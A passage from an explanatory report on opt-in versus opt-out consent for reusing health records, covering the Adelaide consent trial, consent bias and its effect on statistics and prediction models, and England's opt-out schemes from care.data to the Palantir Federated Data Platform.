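Nearly three-quarters of families would have returned neither form, so the letter the hospital sent determined whether their babies' records were included. Chance differences between the groups could move this figure by about four points either way. The figure also assumes that no family would have returned both forms. If some would have, subtracting both the 21.3% and the 4.4% counts them twice, and the true figure is higher by no more than 4.4 points.

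Neither consent rate measures what this middle group wanted. Based on the returned forms, the share of families willing to take part could be anywhere from 21.3%, if everyone in the group objected, to 95.6%, if everyone in it was happy to take part, though both extremes are unlikely.

The middle group's share of the public also varies. *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent* (Berry, Ryan and colleagues, 2011) lists five earlier trials of the two procedures in other kinds of medical research. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two rates, which is the size of the middle group if the same assumptions hold.

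| What people were asked to join | How | People | Opt-in | Opt-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of low-birth-weight babies, UK | In person | 69 | 79% | 97% | 18 |
| Follow-up trial for high-risk babies, US | In person | 57 | 75% | 91% | 16 |
| Storage of tissue after cancer surgery, Netherlands | In person | 133 | 85% | 97% | 12 |
| Research on angina, UK | Letter, then a reminder or phone call | 510 | 48% | 59% | 11 |
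| Test of bowel screening aids, Australia | Letter | 152 | 51% | 90% | 39 |
| Vaccine safety study, Adelaide | Letter | 1,129 | 21% | 96% | 74 |

The default changed the outcome for far fewer people when a nurse or doctor explained the request, or when someone followed up the letter. Most of the earlier trials were small and the first was not randomized, so the exact gaps are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that much of the middle group in Adelaide existed because researchers asked only once, by post, in the weeks after a birth. Berry estimates that reminders might have raised the opt-in rate to about 30%.

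In the Dutch trial, a third group of 131 patients got only a routine hospital leaflet telling them to inform their doctor if they objected. None of them did. About 3% of the patients who had the same choice explained in person refused. The numbers are too small to prove much, but a scheme may have no refusals just because patients haven't noticed it.

### What the silent parents wanted

Berry's team phoned the families when the babies were ten weeks old and interviewed a parent in 91% of them. In the opt-in group, 45% said they had wanted to take part, but only 20% of the group had wanted to and sent the form. About a quarter of the group was therefore willing but left out, and many of these parents had been busy with a new baby. In the opt-out group, 10% said they did not want to take part, but most of them had not returned the form either, so 7% of the group was in the study against their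 wishes.

Saunders's proposal, discussed in the previous section, is to write to everyone about organ donation and have only the unwilling return a form. The opt-out group in Adelaide was approached in almost exactly this way, and about two-thirds of the unwilling did not respond. Some of them had no objection to the use of the data but thought they did not qualify. But 11% of the opt-out group said they never got the letter, 12% did not understand it and 15% had given it no thought. These parents were in a much worse position than Simmons's board members, who all hear the chairman's question.

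Out of every hundred families, opt-in left out about 25 willing ones and opt-out included about 7 unwilling ones. Opt-in therefore did less harm if using a family's records against their wishes is more than about three and a half times as bad as leaving out a family that wanted to help. People who think of consent as a right will probably put the ratio higher than that, and people worried about undetected vaccine side effects may put it lower.

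A flaw in the interviews makes even these figures uncertain. The team had assigned parents to the groups at random, so similar shares of each group should have wanted to take part, yet 60% of the opt-out group said they did, compared with 45% of the opt-in group. The team counted parents in the opt-out group who "did not object" or "didn't mind" as wanting to take part, which may be one reason for the gap. Parents whose records were already in the study may also have come to think that they had wanted this. Either way, the default affected the parents' reported wishes as well as their participation.

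Later in the interview, both groups answered the same question, and their answers barely differed. Only 3% opposed linking the records under any arrangement, while 30% were content for researchers to link them without asking, 40% preferred an opt-out and 24% wanted researchers to get permission first. Most of the middle group therefore probably did not mind this use. But the 24% supported the study and still thought that it needed their agreement, and under an opt-out, researchers would use most of these parents' records without it. Parents may also have wanted to sound helpful to an interviewer connected with the hospital, and checking the safety of babies' vaccines is an unusually sympathetic purpose. A company that wanted hospital records to train a commercial model could not assume the same support.

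Parents who opted in did not always understand what they had agreed to. When interviewers read out six kinds of record and asked which two the study would link, 60% of those who had opted in chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who had not opted out. Parents who opted in were also older than the rest and more often had a partner and a university degree. None of the 13 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander parents who were asked to opt in did so.

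### Making everyone answer

A third group of Adelaide parents, required to tick yes or no before leaving the hospital, could have shown what the middle group would choose. Suppose 80% had ticked yes. About 21% would have opted in anyway, so the other 59 points would have come from the middle group, and roughly four in five of that group would have been willing. If only 40% had ticked yes, about a quarter of the middle group would have been willing. The actual trial's results are compatible with either possibility.

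The organ donation experiments included a group that had to choose, with no default. In the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the donation rate was 11 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in, and about 7 points higher when people had to choose. So about two-thirds of the people whose answer depended on the default would have chosen to donate. In the original experiment, the share was over 90%. Opt-out therefore predicted people's choices better than opt-in did, at least for a hypothetical decision about organs.

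The middle group can also lean towards refusing. *Reconsidering privacy choices* reports an online experiment in which participants disclosed sensitive information and then decided whether to log in, which would link what they had disclosed to their personal information. Significantly fewer logged in when they had to choose than when linking was the default. The default's influence grew when participants were asked repeatedly. Health records seem closer to this case than to organ donation, because the worry is about who learns what. But parents in Adelaide were relaxed about linking records for vaccine safety, so the purpose probably matters as much as the kind of data.

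*Ethically Deployed Defaults* finds that getting people to state a preference weakens the influence of defaults, but some people may not have one. When Virginia required residents to choose about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A form that offered only yes or no would have recorded these people as having decided.

Wording can also distort the answer. In the experiment on health surveys, Chandrashekar and colleagues gave some participants no default and asked them to answer yes or no to "Notify me about more health surveys". With this wording, 93% agreed to hear more, but only 25% did when the statement began "Do NOT notify me". Many participants probably overlooked the "NOT", since one word is unlikely to have changed so many minds. They were mostly paid survey-takers who wanted more surveys, so they clicked yes either way. A similar question about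 receiving more information on organ donation supports this explanation. Only 25% agreed to receive it under the positive wording, but 65% did under the negative wording. Patients could likewise overlook the "not" on an opt-out form that asks them to tick a box if they do not want their data shared.

One trial shows a way to use an opt-out without treating silence as permission. Researchers on a long-running British birth cohort wanted to visit young people who had lost touch with the study. *A randomised controlled trial comparing opt-in and opt-out home visits* compared visiting only those who agreed in advance with visiting everyone who did not object. The default decided only whether a fieldworker would visit, and the fieldworker then asked in person for consent to link the young person's records. Under opt-in visits, 3 of 150 young people consented to linkage, compared with 22 of 150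 under opt-out visits. Everyone asked about linkage said yes, although they had already agreed to rejoin the study. Most of the young people still did not consent, and home visits would be far too expensive for a national scheme, but a GP could ask patients the same question at their next appointment.

### When people distrust whoever set the default

If people follow a default partly because they read it as advice, it should work less well when they distrust the adviser. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers that found this. In *Choice architecture 2.0*, Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) suggest that people who face a default may ask themselves what its designer wants them to choose, and why. UCLA Anderson Review's account of the paper adds that they may also ask what others will think of their choice. Someone who dislikes the answers may do the opposite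 of what the designer intended.

Krijnen and colleagues' main example is from the Netherlands, where the lower house of parliament narrowly passed a bill in 2016 to make organ donation opt-out from 2020. The vote set off a surge of people registering as non-donors, and the researchers report that the rate of these registrations fell slowly over the following months. They still expect the change to increase the number of consenting donors in the long run, but they regret that the legislature did not prevent the backlash.

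Heavy publicity around the Dutch vote may have prompted people who had always meant to refuse but had never got round to it. Distrust of the government is another possible cause. The case was not an experiment, and registration figures alone can't separate the two explanations. In either case, people left the middle group because something had drawn their attention to the choice. This is a reason for caution about the refusal rate of any quiet opt-out scheme, including the 4.4% in Adelaide. That rate measures how many people object while the scheme attracts little notice, and a public row could raise it quickly even if the scheme used data in the same way.

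## Consent rates in practice and who goes missing from the data

Few studies have recorded an opt-in rate as low as Adelaide's 21.3%. De Man and colleagues searched for studies of real decisions about reusing health records and found 13 that used only an opt-in. Of the 72,418 people approached in these studies, 84% agreed. In the one study that used only an opt-out, in Minnesota, 96.8% of the 2,463 patients stayed in. The 84% comes mostly from three large studies that asked in unusually favourable ways, so the difference between the two rates, about 13 patients in every hundred, may understate how many a health service would lose by switching from opt-out to opt-in.

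### Why 84% is not a typical opt-in rate

Those three studies supplied 83% of the people in the pool, and in each of them someone asked people directly for consent. Interviewers for a US vaccination survey asked the parents of 33,344 children at the end of a phone call. A US hospital gave 15,789 patients a consent form when they registered, and clinicians in New Zealand asked 10,886 breast cancer patients at their first hospital visit. Across these three studies, 88% agreed, compared with 66% in the other ten.

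Consent rates are much lower when people are asked by post, averaging 56.5% in De Man and colleagues' review, compared with 85.5% for spoken requests and 90.3% for forms handed out at registration or intake. Reminders help, though probably by less than the review suggests. It gives a rate of 75.5% for postal studies that sent reminders, but the figures in its own table come to about 61%, compared with 53% for studies that sent none.

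Consent rates also depend on who asks and who is asked. When the medical director of a Minnesota health plan wrote to 140 members about research on painkillers and seizures, 18.6% consented. Of 1,061 British stroke patients asked by their hospital, 99% consented. Most of the reviewed studies involved people with a particular diagnosis, who have more reason to care about research on it than the general public does. *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns* cites German acceptance rates for broad consent of 86.9% in a cancer registry and 58.9% among a hospital's outpatients.

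A Swiss hospital wrote to 44,819 people after their stay, asking to use their records and samples. According to *REPRESENT*, only 23% signed, a result close to Adelaide's. Adding this one study to the review's pool would cut the average from 84% to 61%.

In the Minnesota study, researchers posted a form asking for a yes or a no and sent three reminders, and 82% of patients replied. State law let the researchers count patients who didn't reply as consenting, so the review classes the study as an opt-out. But about 79% had said yes, and the default decided for fewer than one patient in five, compared with nearly three-quarters of families in Adelaide.

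### What happened when a hospital began to ask

Until January 2020, Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used patients' records and leftover tissue for research unless they objected, and fewer than 1% did. An internal check found that about nine in ten patients did not know about this use. The hospital then started asking new patients to say yes or no, either through an online account before their first visit or at the registration desk. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (Lutomski and Manders, 2024) reports that, of 101,437 patients, 65.3% consented, 7.9% refused and 26.8% never answered.

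Of the patients who answered, 11% refused, more than ten times the share who had objected under the opt-out. This was not an experiment, and some people may have refused because they misunderstood the question. The refusal rate was highest in the fertility department, at 17%, perhaps because patients worried about their embryos, though the consent did not cover them. Still, the obvious explanation for most of the gap is that few patients had known there was anything to object to. Objections had begun rising under the opt-out after the hospital added an opt-out button to patients' online accounts.

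Most of the patients who never answered were probably willing to consent. Early in the scheme, staff tried to phone 700 of them, and 363 gave an answer. Of these, 87% consented, almost the same share as among patients who had answered without a call. Many had missed the question or thought they had already agreed.

Some groups were much more likely than others to go missing:

| Patients | Consented | Refused | No answer |
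|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| Aged 80 or over | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Born in the Netherlands | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Born in Turkey | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Born in Morocco | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Born in Syria | 44% | 13% | 43% |

The hospital at first explained the choice only in Dutch and English, which may be why some patients did not reply. An opt-out would keep the records of everyone who did not reply (the last column). It would still exclude the Moroccan-born patients who refused, if they knew about the opt-out and could use it easily. Switching to an opt-out therefore reduces consent bias by including both willing people who never replied and unwilling people who never found out they could opt out.

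### Who consents

De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be men, to be well educated, to have higher incomes and to be in better health, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the four studies that compared the sexes found that women consented less often. Both studies of education found that people who consented were better educated, but in one of them, a study of young people in secure care, the researchers did not know the education level of 47% of those who refused. One of the two studies of income, the Adelaide trial, found a difference, with the richest households about twice as likely to opt in as the poorest.

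Whether patients who consent are sicker or healthier than those who don't seems to depend on how patients are asked. In the New Zealand cancer study, 13% of the patients who did not consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who did. But the Swiss patients who signed were sicker than those who did not reply. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern at a German GP practice, where 76.1% of consenters had a chronic illness, compared with 51.6% of other patients. Consenters also had more contacts with the practice, 15.0 a year against 9.2. People who come in often have more chances to be asked, whereas staff may hesitate to hand a form to someone who is gravely ill. Some of the New Zealand patients may never have been offered one.

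Some patients cannot give consent. *Broad consent in the emergency department* reports that only 48.6% of the 1,138 patients approached at four German emergency departments were able to consent. The most common obstacle was language. Illness can also affect whether patients agree. When researchers asked 15 patients on a Dutch psychiatric unit for their records, six declined, and *Delivery and delay of guideline pharmacological, psychological, and social interventions* reports that patients with severe paranoia were over-represented among them. An ethics board then allowed the study to use an opt-out, which kept such patients in the data. However, an opt-out gives little real choice to someone who can't understand the explanation.

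The review's two opt-out studies found no difference in education, income or health between those who refused and those who stayed in. This is weak evidence that opt-outs avoid bias. Each trait was examined in only one study, and in Adelaide only 25 families refused, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### How missing patients mislead researchers

Every opt-out leaves researchers with fewer people to study. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, imagine a rare cancer that rises from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people each year. A study of 10 million adults' records would then expect 122 cases in a year instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves the count by about ten, so the study could miss the increase. Its power, the probability that it detects a change of this size, is 80%. If 5% of people opt out at random, the power falls to 78%,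 and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. Researchers can make up for random losses by collecting data for longer, which in this example means about 19 extra days for a 5% loss and three months for a 20% loss.

A longer study does not remove consent bias, because it only collects more records from the same kinds of people. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% had a rare cancer, with the two conditions unrelated. If anxiety affects who opts out but cancer does not, the remaining records still show no connection, because the anxious patients who stay are as likely to have cancer as those who leave. If both conditions affect opting out, a false connection can appear.

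As a hypothetical example, suppose that 4% of people with neither condition opt out, 12% of people with just one, and 36% of people with both. Overall, 4.9% of the population would opt out, close to England's actual rate.

| | Share with cancer, everyone | Share with cancer, after opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| People with anxiety | 10,000 of 1,000,000 (1.00%) | 6,400 of 877,600 (0.73%) |
| People without anxiety | 90,000 of 9,000,000 (1.00%) | 79,200 of 8,632,800 (0.92%) |

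Anxiety now appears to cut the risk of cancer by a fifth. The size of the error depends mainly on how many people with both conditions opt out. If 20% of them did so instead of 36%, the apparent reduction would be less than 1%. Tazare and colleagues are right that modest opt-out rates can create false associations, but at England's rate, opt-outs would have to be very uneven to create a large one.

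Researchers often correct for missing people by weighting the data. If young women are scarce, each young woman in the data counts for more. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* cites Rothstein and Shoben, who think that people overestimate consent bias and that statistics can correct it, a view that others dispute. Weighting requires knowing how the missing people differ. The NHS publishes opt-outs by age, by sex and by area, but not by illness, so nobody outside the NHS can work out the weights for anxiety or cancer.

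### What missing groups do to a trained model

No published study appears to have measured how opt-outs affect a trained model. The closest evidence comes from studies in which patients were missing from the data for other reasons. The evidence covers accuracy, meaning how well a model distinguishes patients who will fall ill from those who won't, and calibration, meaning how closely its predicted risks match actual rates of illness. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will fall ill.

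Suppose a model predicts Janet's risk of kidney failure from test results alone, and patients with her results have a 10% risk. In one small ethnic group, patients with the same results have a 20% risk. If that group is missing from the training data, the model will give its members a risk of 10%. If their records are added and make up a tenth of the data, the estimate for everyone rises only to 11%. To correct it, the developers also have to include group membership as an input. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) found in simulations that models that did not use group membership were miscalibrated for groups whose outcomes differed for the same inputs, and that using it made the models well calibrated.

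A poorly calibrated risk model can undermine a patient's consent to treatment. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, points out that if a model underestimates the risk of complications for some group, patients in that group may agree to operations without knowing the real danger. If it overestimates the risk, it may deter them from surgery that would help them.

Accuracy can also suffer when a whole group is absent. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, from 2023, describes a liver cancer model trained only on men. Given one man who would develop the cancer and one who would not, it rated the first as higher risk 92.7% of the time, compared with 83.4% for similar pairs of women. A model trained on both sexes did better than either single-sex model. This is an extreme case, because no opt-out removes half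 the population.

Wei, Benson and Capan (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, tested something closer to an opt-out. They took the records of 119,871 patients at two US hospitals and removed the patients whom an attacker could most easily identify, who were disproportionately older people, frequent patients and members of minorities. They then trained six kinds of model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Precision, the share of the models' alarms that were correct, fell by 8% to 34%. Recall, the share of sepsis cases that the models caught, fell by 17% to 42% in five of the six. But Wei and colleagues removed between 12% and 47% of patients, depending on how they defined the risk, and sepsis was more common among those they removed, so the training data lost many sepsis cases as well as particular groups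 of people.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) presents a way to estimate, before a model is used, the worst performance to expect across the whole population when the training data covers only part of it. In tests that simulated biased selection from a large US research database, performance was no worse than the estimate in 97% of cases, while the best of the usual weighting methods was too optimistic in 18%. Liu and colleagues deliberately picked prediction tasks on which selection did serious harm, so these results don't show how often it does. Their method also needs whole-population averages for every trait that might affect selection. For England's opt-outs, these would have to include the health of people who have objected.

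Models do not always make worse predictions for groups that fare badly elsewhere. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* found that models predicting childhood obesity worked slightly better for African American children and for those on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Developers have to test a model on each group to learn how well it works for that group, and they can't do so for people whose records they aren't allowed to use.

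### Whether 5% is enough to matter

The privacy campaign group medConfidential thinks that researchers exaggerate the damage from opt-outs. Its *Opt out rates over time* (November 2025) argues that opt-outs have "no material effect" on research and that the case against them is "always hypothetical". It notes that opt-out rates are about the same in rich and poor areas, and Tazare and colleagues likewise found no clear trend. It adds that the GP data collected during the pandemic left out patients with a Type 1 opt-out. medConfidential argues that researchers would have said so loudly if this had spoiled any results. It also argues that researchers who look for an effect and find none rarely publish.

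It is fair to call the harm hypothetical, since Tazare and colleagues use invented examples. They also report that in May 2021, a large database of GP records that excludes people who have opted out still broadly matched the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. However, the national opt-out rate nearly doubled the following month, and a database that matches the population on all four traits can still underrepresent people with a particular illness.

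Another of medConfidential's examples is weaker. The group says the managers of England's cancer register wrongly predicted disaster from the national opt-out. But the register has a separate opt-out, so its survival is little evidence of the national one's effect. The silence of pandemic researchers is also poor evidence, because they had no complete dataset to compare theirs with.

The share of people missing from a dataset limits how wrong some results can be. If 10% of the patients in a dataset have diabetes and 5% of the population has opted out, the true share with diabetes must be between 9.5% (if none of those who opted out have it) and 14.5% (if all of them do). With 35% of patients missing, as at Radboud under opt-in, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. For common conditions, medConfidential is probably right that England's opt-outs do little harm to overall figures. Figures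 for rare conditions are less reliable, because the 5% who opted out could in principle include most of the people who have one.

NHS England could test directly whether opt-outs make a model perform worse. It holds hospital records for people with a national opt-out, so it could train the same model with and without those records and publish only the difference in performance. But this would use the objectors' records for research, which they asked the NHS not to do. A less intrusive test would start with a complete dataset from volunteers, remove 5% of the records in various patterns and retrain the model each time. This would show how uneven opting out has to be before it harms performance. To find out how uneven it actually is, the NHS would have to count opt-outs by illness and ethnicity, and even that means looking at objectors' records.

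## England's opt-out schemes and the reactions to them, 2013 to 2026

England's research data is missing the 5% of patients who opted out. About four in ten of them did so in June 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect everyone's GP records. More than a million people had objected to an earlier plan, care.data. The Federated Data Platform, which the US software company Palantir supplies to the NHS, has caused public argument since 2023 but far fewer opt-outs.

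### care.data, 2013 to 2016

NHS England announced care.data in 2013. Each month, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the national data body later renamed NHS Digital, would extract records from GP practices and link them to the hospital records it already held. According to Presser, Hruskova and colleagues in *Care.data and access to UK health records*, the centre planned to take each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and sex, along with diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure. It would leave out handwritten notes and some sensitive facts, including HIV status, abortions and fertility treatment. Approved buyers, including drug companies, universities and think tanks, could obtain pseudonymised records of individual patients. The centre acknowledged in 2013 that someone might maliciously re-identify patients from such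 records.

The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised patients two ways to object. A Type 1 objection kept the GP record at the practice. A Type 2 objection let the centre collect identifiable information but not pass it on. Most patients could learn of these options only from a leaflet sent to households in January 2014. NHS England had set up an advisory group for care.data two months after the programme began. In an account published by Understanding Patient Data (2018), an organisation that explains how the NHS uses records, a member of the group said that the leaflet arrived among pizza menus and that its only instruction for opting out was to tell the practice.

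GPs were unhappy too. NHS England at first expected them to tell patients about the scheme, with little time or money to do it. The law required them both to protect patients' confidentiality and to hand over their records. Presser and colleagues report that three-quarters of GPs wanted an opt-in.

The press turned against the scheme in early 2014, when it emerged that drug companies and insurers had been buying patient information from the centre for years. The centre had sold data it already held, not GP records collected under care.data, but the sales gave people a reason to doubt how the new records would be handled. NHS England paused the programme after six weeks of worsening headlines. Sir Nick Partridge then reviewed the data releases between 2005 and 2013 and found significant lapses. The centre accepted his recommendations and tightened its controls.

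Meanwhile, the centre was not acting on Type 2 objections. As first worded, they could have had side effects, such as stopping a patient's invitations to cancer screening. In 2015 the centre acknowledged that it had not put the objections of about 700,000 people into effect. It began to do so only in April 2016, so for two years these patients had no more protection than those who had not objected.

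Another figure in circulation, about 1.5 million objectors, probably refers to Type 1 objections. The first official statistics, from May 2016, recorded 1,461,877 of these, according to medConfidential's timeline of opt-outs. The 700,000 figure was an earlier estimate of Type 2 objections. The 2016 statistics recorded 1,228,832 of those, so the estimate was either too low or soon out of date. Adding the two 2016 totals would count most people twice, because a single family form covered both objections and almost everyone who made one also made the other. So probably not many more than 1.5 million people had objected, or about 2.6% of patients at the practices that sent in figures. Nobody published a count before 2016, so there is no way to tell how many of them objected during the six weeks of headlines.

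In July 2016 Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, recommended a single opt-out that would depend on what the data was used for, and the government closed care.data. The National Data Opt-Out followed in May 2018. The NHS converted Type 2 objections into national opt-outs but kept Type 1, so patients had two opt-outs instead of the one Caldicott had recommended. A family that had once used one form now needed a paper form for the practice, a separate online request for each person aged 13 or over, and another paper form for younger children.

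The NHS wrote to people whose objections it was converting, but not to the other 55 million patients. medConfidential uses these letters to rebut a claim by NHS England that some GPs had opted out all their patients without telling them. It argues that if this were true, many people would have been surprised by the letter and opted back in, but the number of opt-outs kept rising. This is reasonable evidence that GPs did not do this on a very large scale. However, a patient whose GP had acted without asking could have ignored the letter, so medConfidential is relying on the sort of silence that it would not accept as consent to share data.

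### Six weeks' notice in 2021

On 12 May 2021 the government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, under which NHS Digital would hold the coded GP records of patients across England in one pseudonymised database. Patients who wanted to keep their records out had until 23 June, six weeks later, to get a Type 1 opt-out form to their GP practice before the first extraction. NHS Digital publicised the plan through its website, GP practices and the press, but did not write to patients individually. Campaigners who thought the plan secretive also urged people to use the national opt-out, which had no deadline and was much easier to find.

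Tazare and colleagues found that the national opt-out register grew by 1,339,862 people in June, from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients, and reached 5.39% by 1 November. Opt-outs rose much more in some groups than in others.

| Patients | Opted out, end of May 2021 | Opted out, end of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.77% | 4.97% |
| Female | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Male | 2.51% | 4.41% |
| Aged 0 to 9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
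| Aged 20 to 29 | 2.88% | 5.70% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 60 to 69 | 3.18% | 5.77% |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 or over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

Before June, people in their seventies had the highest opt-out rate. By the end of the month, people in their thirties had overtaken them, and women and girls made up 57% of the increase. Adults of an age to have young children were opting out faster than anyone else, yet the rate for children under ten hardly changed. The procedure is the likelier explanation, though parents may have been less worried about their children's records than their own. Adults could opt out online in minutes, while the NHS's *Make your choice about sharing data from your health records* still directs parents of children under 13 to a form they have to download and send in. Difficulty with the online service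 may also partly explain the low rate among the oldest patients.

Rates also varied by place, from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham at the end of June. The increase during the month ranged from 14% in Blackpool to 220% in Leicester, and tended to be smallest where rates were already highest. Large local differences had existed since at least 2017, so they partly reflect reactions to care.data. They may also reflect how individual practices behave. medConfidential found that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of all Type 1 opt-outs in England. These practices generally asked new patients directly about opting out, though some may have treated an objection as the safe default.

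Researchers disagree about whether opt-out rates vary with wealth. Tazare and colleagues found no clear trend across individual practices, but the Nuffield Trust's *Questions of trust*, using figures from July 2023, reports a rate about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Both findings could be right, since a modest difference between group averages is hard to see when rates vary widely across thousands of practices. The Nuffield Trust suggests that people in poorer areas may know less about data sharing, in which case their lower opt-out rate doesn't show that they are happier with it.

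Many people who opted out that summer chose the national opt-out, which would not have kept their GP records out of the database. Only a Type 1 opt-out would have done that. The national opt-out rate nearly doubled, while the Type 1 rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.6% to 3.3%. medConfidential blames NHS England for clearly signposting only the national opt-out.

Ministers postponed the collection from July to September. Then in July the health minister Jo Churchill dropped the start date and told GPs the collection would begin only when four conditions were met. NHS Digital had to be able to delete the data of patients who opted out after their records were uploaded. Practices had to clear a backlog of opt-out forms. Researchers would have to use the data inside a secure data environment, and the government had to run a campaign to tell patients about the scheme.

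The promise to delete data went further than the national opt-out, which lets a team keep data it received before the patient objected. Because of the backlog, counts of Type 1 opt-outs from that summer understate how many people had tried to object.

### The Federated Data Platform, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 NHS England awarded a group of companies led by Palantir a contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, describes the platform as software that sits over the NHS's existing datasets and lets staff see them together. A hospital can use it to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. Each participating hospital trust and each integrated care board, the local body that plans and pays for services, has its own version and is the data controller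 for it. NHS England runs a national version.

Unlike the companies that bought data from the old information centre, Palantir handles records on the NHS's instructions and may not use them for its own purposes. Many objections concern the company itself. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, cites Palantir's support for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, and argues that such a firm cannot be trusted with patients' data. Other critics worry that the NHS will find it too hard to change supplier.

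The NHS did not offer patients a specific opt-out from the platform, so it set no closing date for objections. The National Data Guardian repeatedly urged officials to explain the safeguards and benefits, and warned of another surge in opt-outs if they did not (Gault, 2024, *Talk to public about data to avoid opt outs, says report*). Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust told MPs in 2026 that the programme had done more to engage the public than earlier ones.

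Patients who asked whether they could opt out got confusing answers. In an early reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister promised that both opt-outs would apply to the platform "where applicable". Understanding Patient Data noted that some people recommended an opt-out to anyone who distrusted the supplier, while others pointed out that opting out would not keep data off the platform. The health department confirmed in a written answer of 4 June 2026 that the National Data Opt-Out does not currently apply to any of the platform's products (UK Parliament, 2026).

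The official reasons for the exclusion vary. The NHS's page for patients gives direct care as the reason. The June answer says this is the reason "in most cases", and adds that data controllers must apply the opt-out if a product's purpose ever requires it. The government's response in Parallel Parliament's *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions* gives two more reasons. A legal direction requires NHS England to process data in the system that feeds the national platform, and no national product uses confidential information to which the opt-out would apply. Direct care alone can't explain the exclusion, because care boards and NHS England use the platform for planning.

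Suppose that Janet Ross objects to Palantir as a software supplier and opts out in the NHS App. Her opt-out would have no effect on Palantir, and her hospital could still use her record on the platform to schedule an operation. But if a university team studying kidney failure applied for identifiable records under section 251, it would no longer receive hers, even though she might well support the study.

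She could instead use her right under the UK GDPR to object to the platform's use of her data. About 44,000 people had done so by the end of September 2026, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). NHS England promised to respond, but it may be able to refuse the objections because the right is limited.

### What changed in 2026

Opposition grew during 2026, partly because of a dispute about who could see patients' records. Data passes from hospitals to the national platform through a system that handles identifiable information. An official privacy risk assessment had named only NHS staff as having access, but Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, reported in July that Palantir staff could see this information too.

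Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, had already apologised to MPs in June at a hearing of the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She called it an error of wording that had not changed who had access. Officials added that the NHS website had described the access correctly since January 2024, and that a separate team within NHS England audited that access. One MP objected that NHS England was therefore auditing itself. When the chair asked whether public concern about Palantir would affect the decision on the contract, Gill replied that the NHS could not choose suppliers based on political preference.

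Gill's successor, James Frith, took public mistrust more seriously. He wrote to the committee's chair, Layla Moran, on 21 August, and the committee published the letter on 2 September as *Correspondence from Minister Frith*. According to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, Frith worried that mistrust of Palantir might make people less willing to share data and was reducing health professionals' support for the platform. He cited about 20,000 national opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 over the four months before his letter.

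Frith attributed the 60,000 opt-outs to greater media interest, while The Next Web attributed them to mistrust in its headline. The letter only partly supports the headline, since Frith presented mistrust as a danger to data sharing but did not name it as the cause of those opt-outs. Both explanations could be true, because people who distrust a company may not opt out until a newspaper reminds them that the company works for the NHS.

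Some of the 60,000 would probably have opted out anyway. The register held just over 3.3 million people in October 2023 and 3.46 million in March 2025, which suggests that it grew by up to about 10,000 a month when there was little publicity. At that rate, up to 40,000 people would have joined in any four months. This estimate is rough because the totals may not be strictly comparable, but Palantir could account for far fewer than 60,000 opt-outs.

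Frith also compared the increase with 2021, when he wrote that the GP data scheme had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. But the published counts put the rate at 2.77% at the end of May 2021. Some of those people may have opted out after the launch on 12 May, but the register already held 1,602,910 people in July 2018, between 2% and 3% of patients. The rate therefore nearly doubled in 2021, rather than rising more than fivefold. The letter overstates the earlier surge, which makes the 2026 increase look smaller by comparison, although at about 0.1% of the population it was small even against the correct figures.

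In July the committee had recommended that the government drop the platform when the contract's first three years ended in early 2027. On 16 November Frith announced that Palantir would stay until 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the government will start looking for a supplier for a new contract in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

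The decision will end the contract, but it also extends it by two years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS had committed itself only until March 2027, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. Frith took up the two-year option and gave up the other two, which could have continued the contract until 2031. Palantir welcomed the news. Hegarty called it progress but feared that ministers would go back on their word. The doctors' group DAUK, in *Palantir* (2026), called it a missed opportunity to begin ending the company's role.

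### What the opt-out counts can show

| Date | People opted out | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
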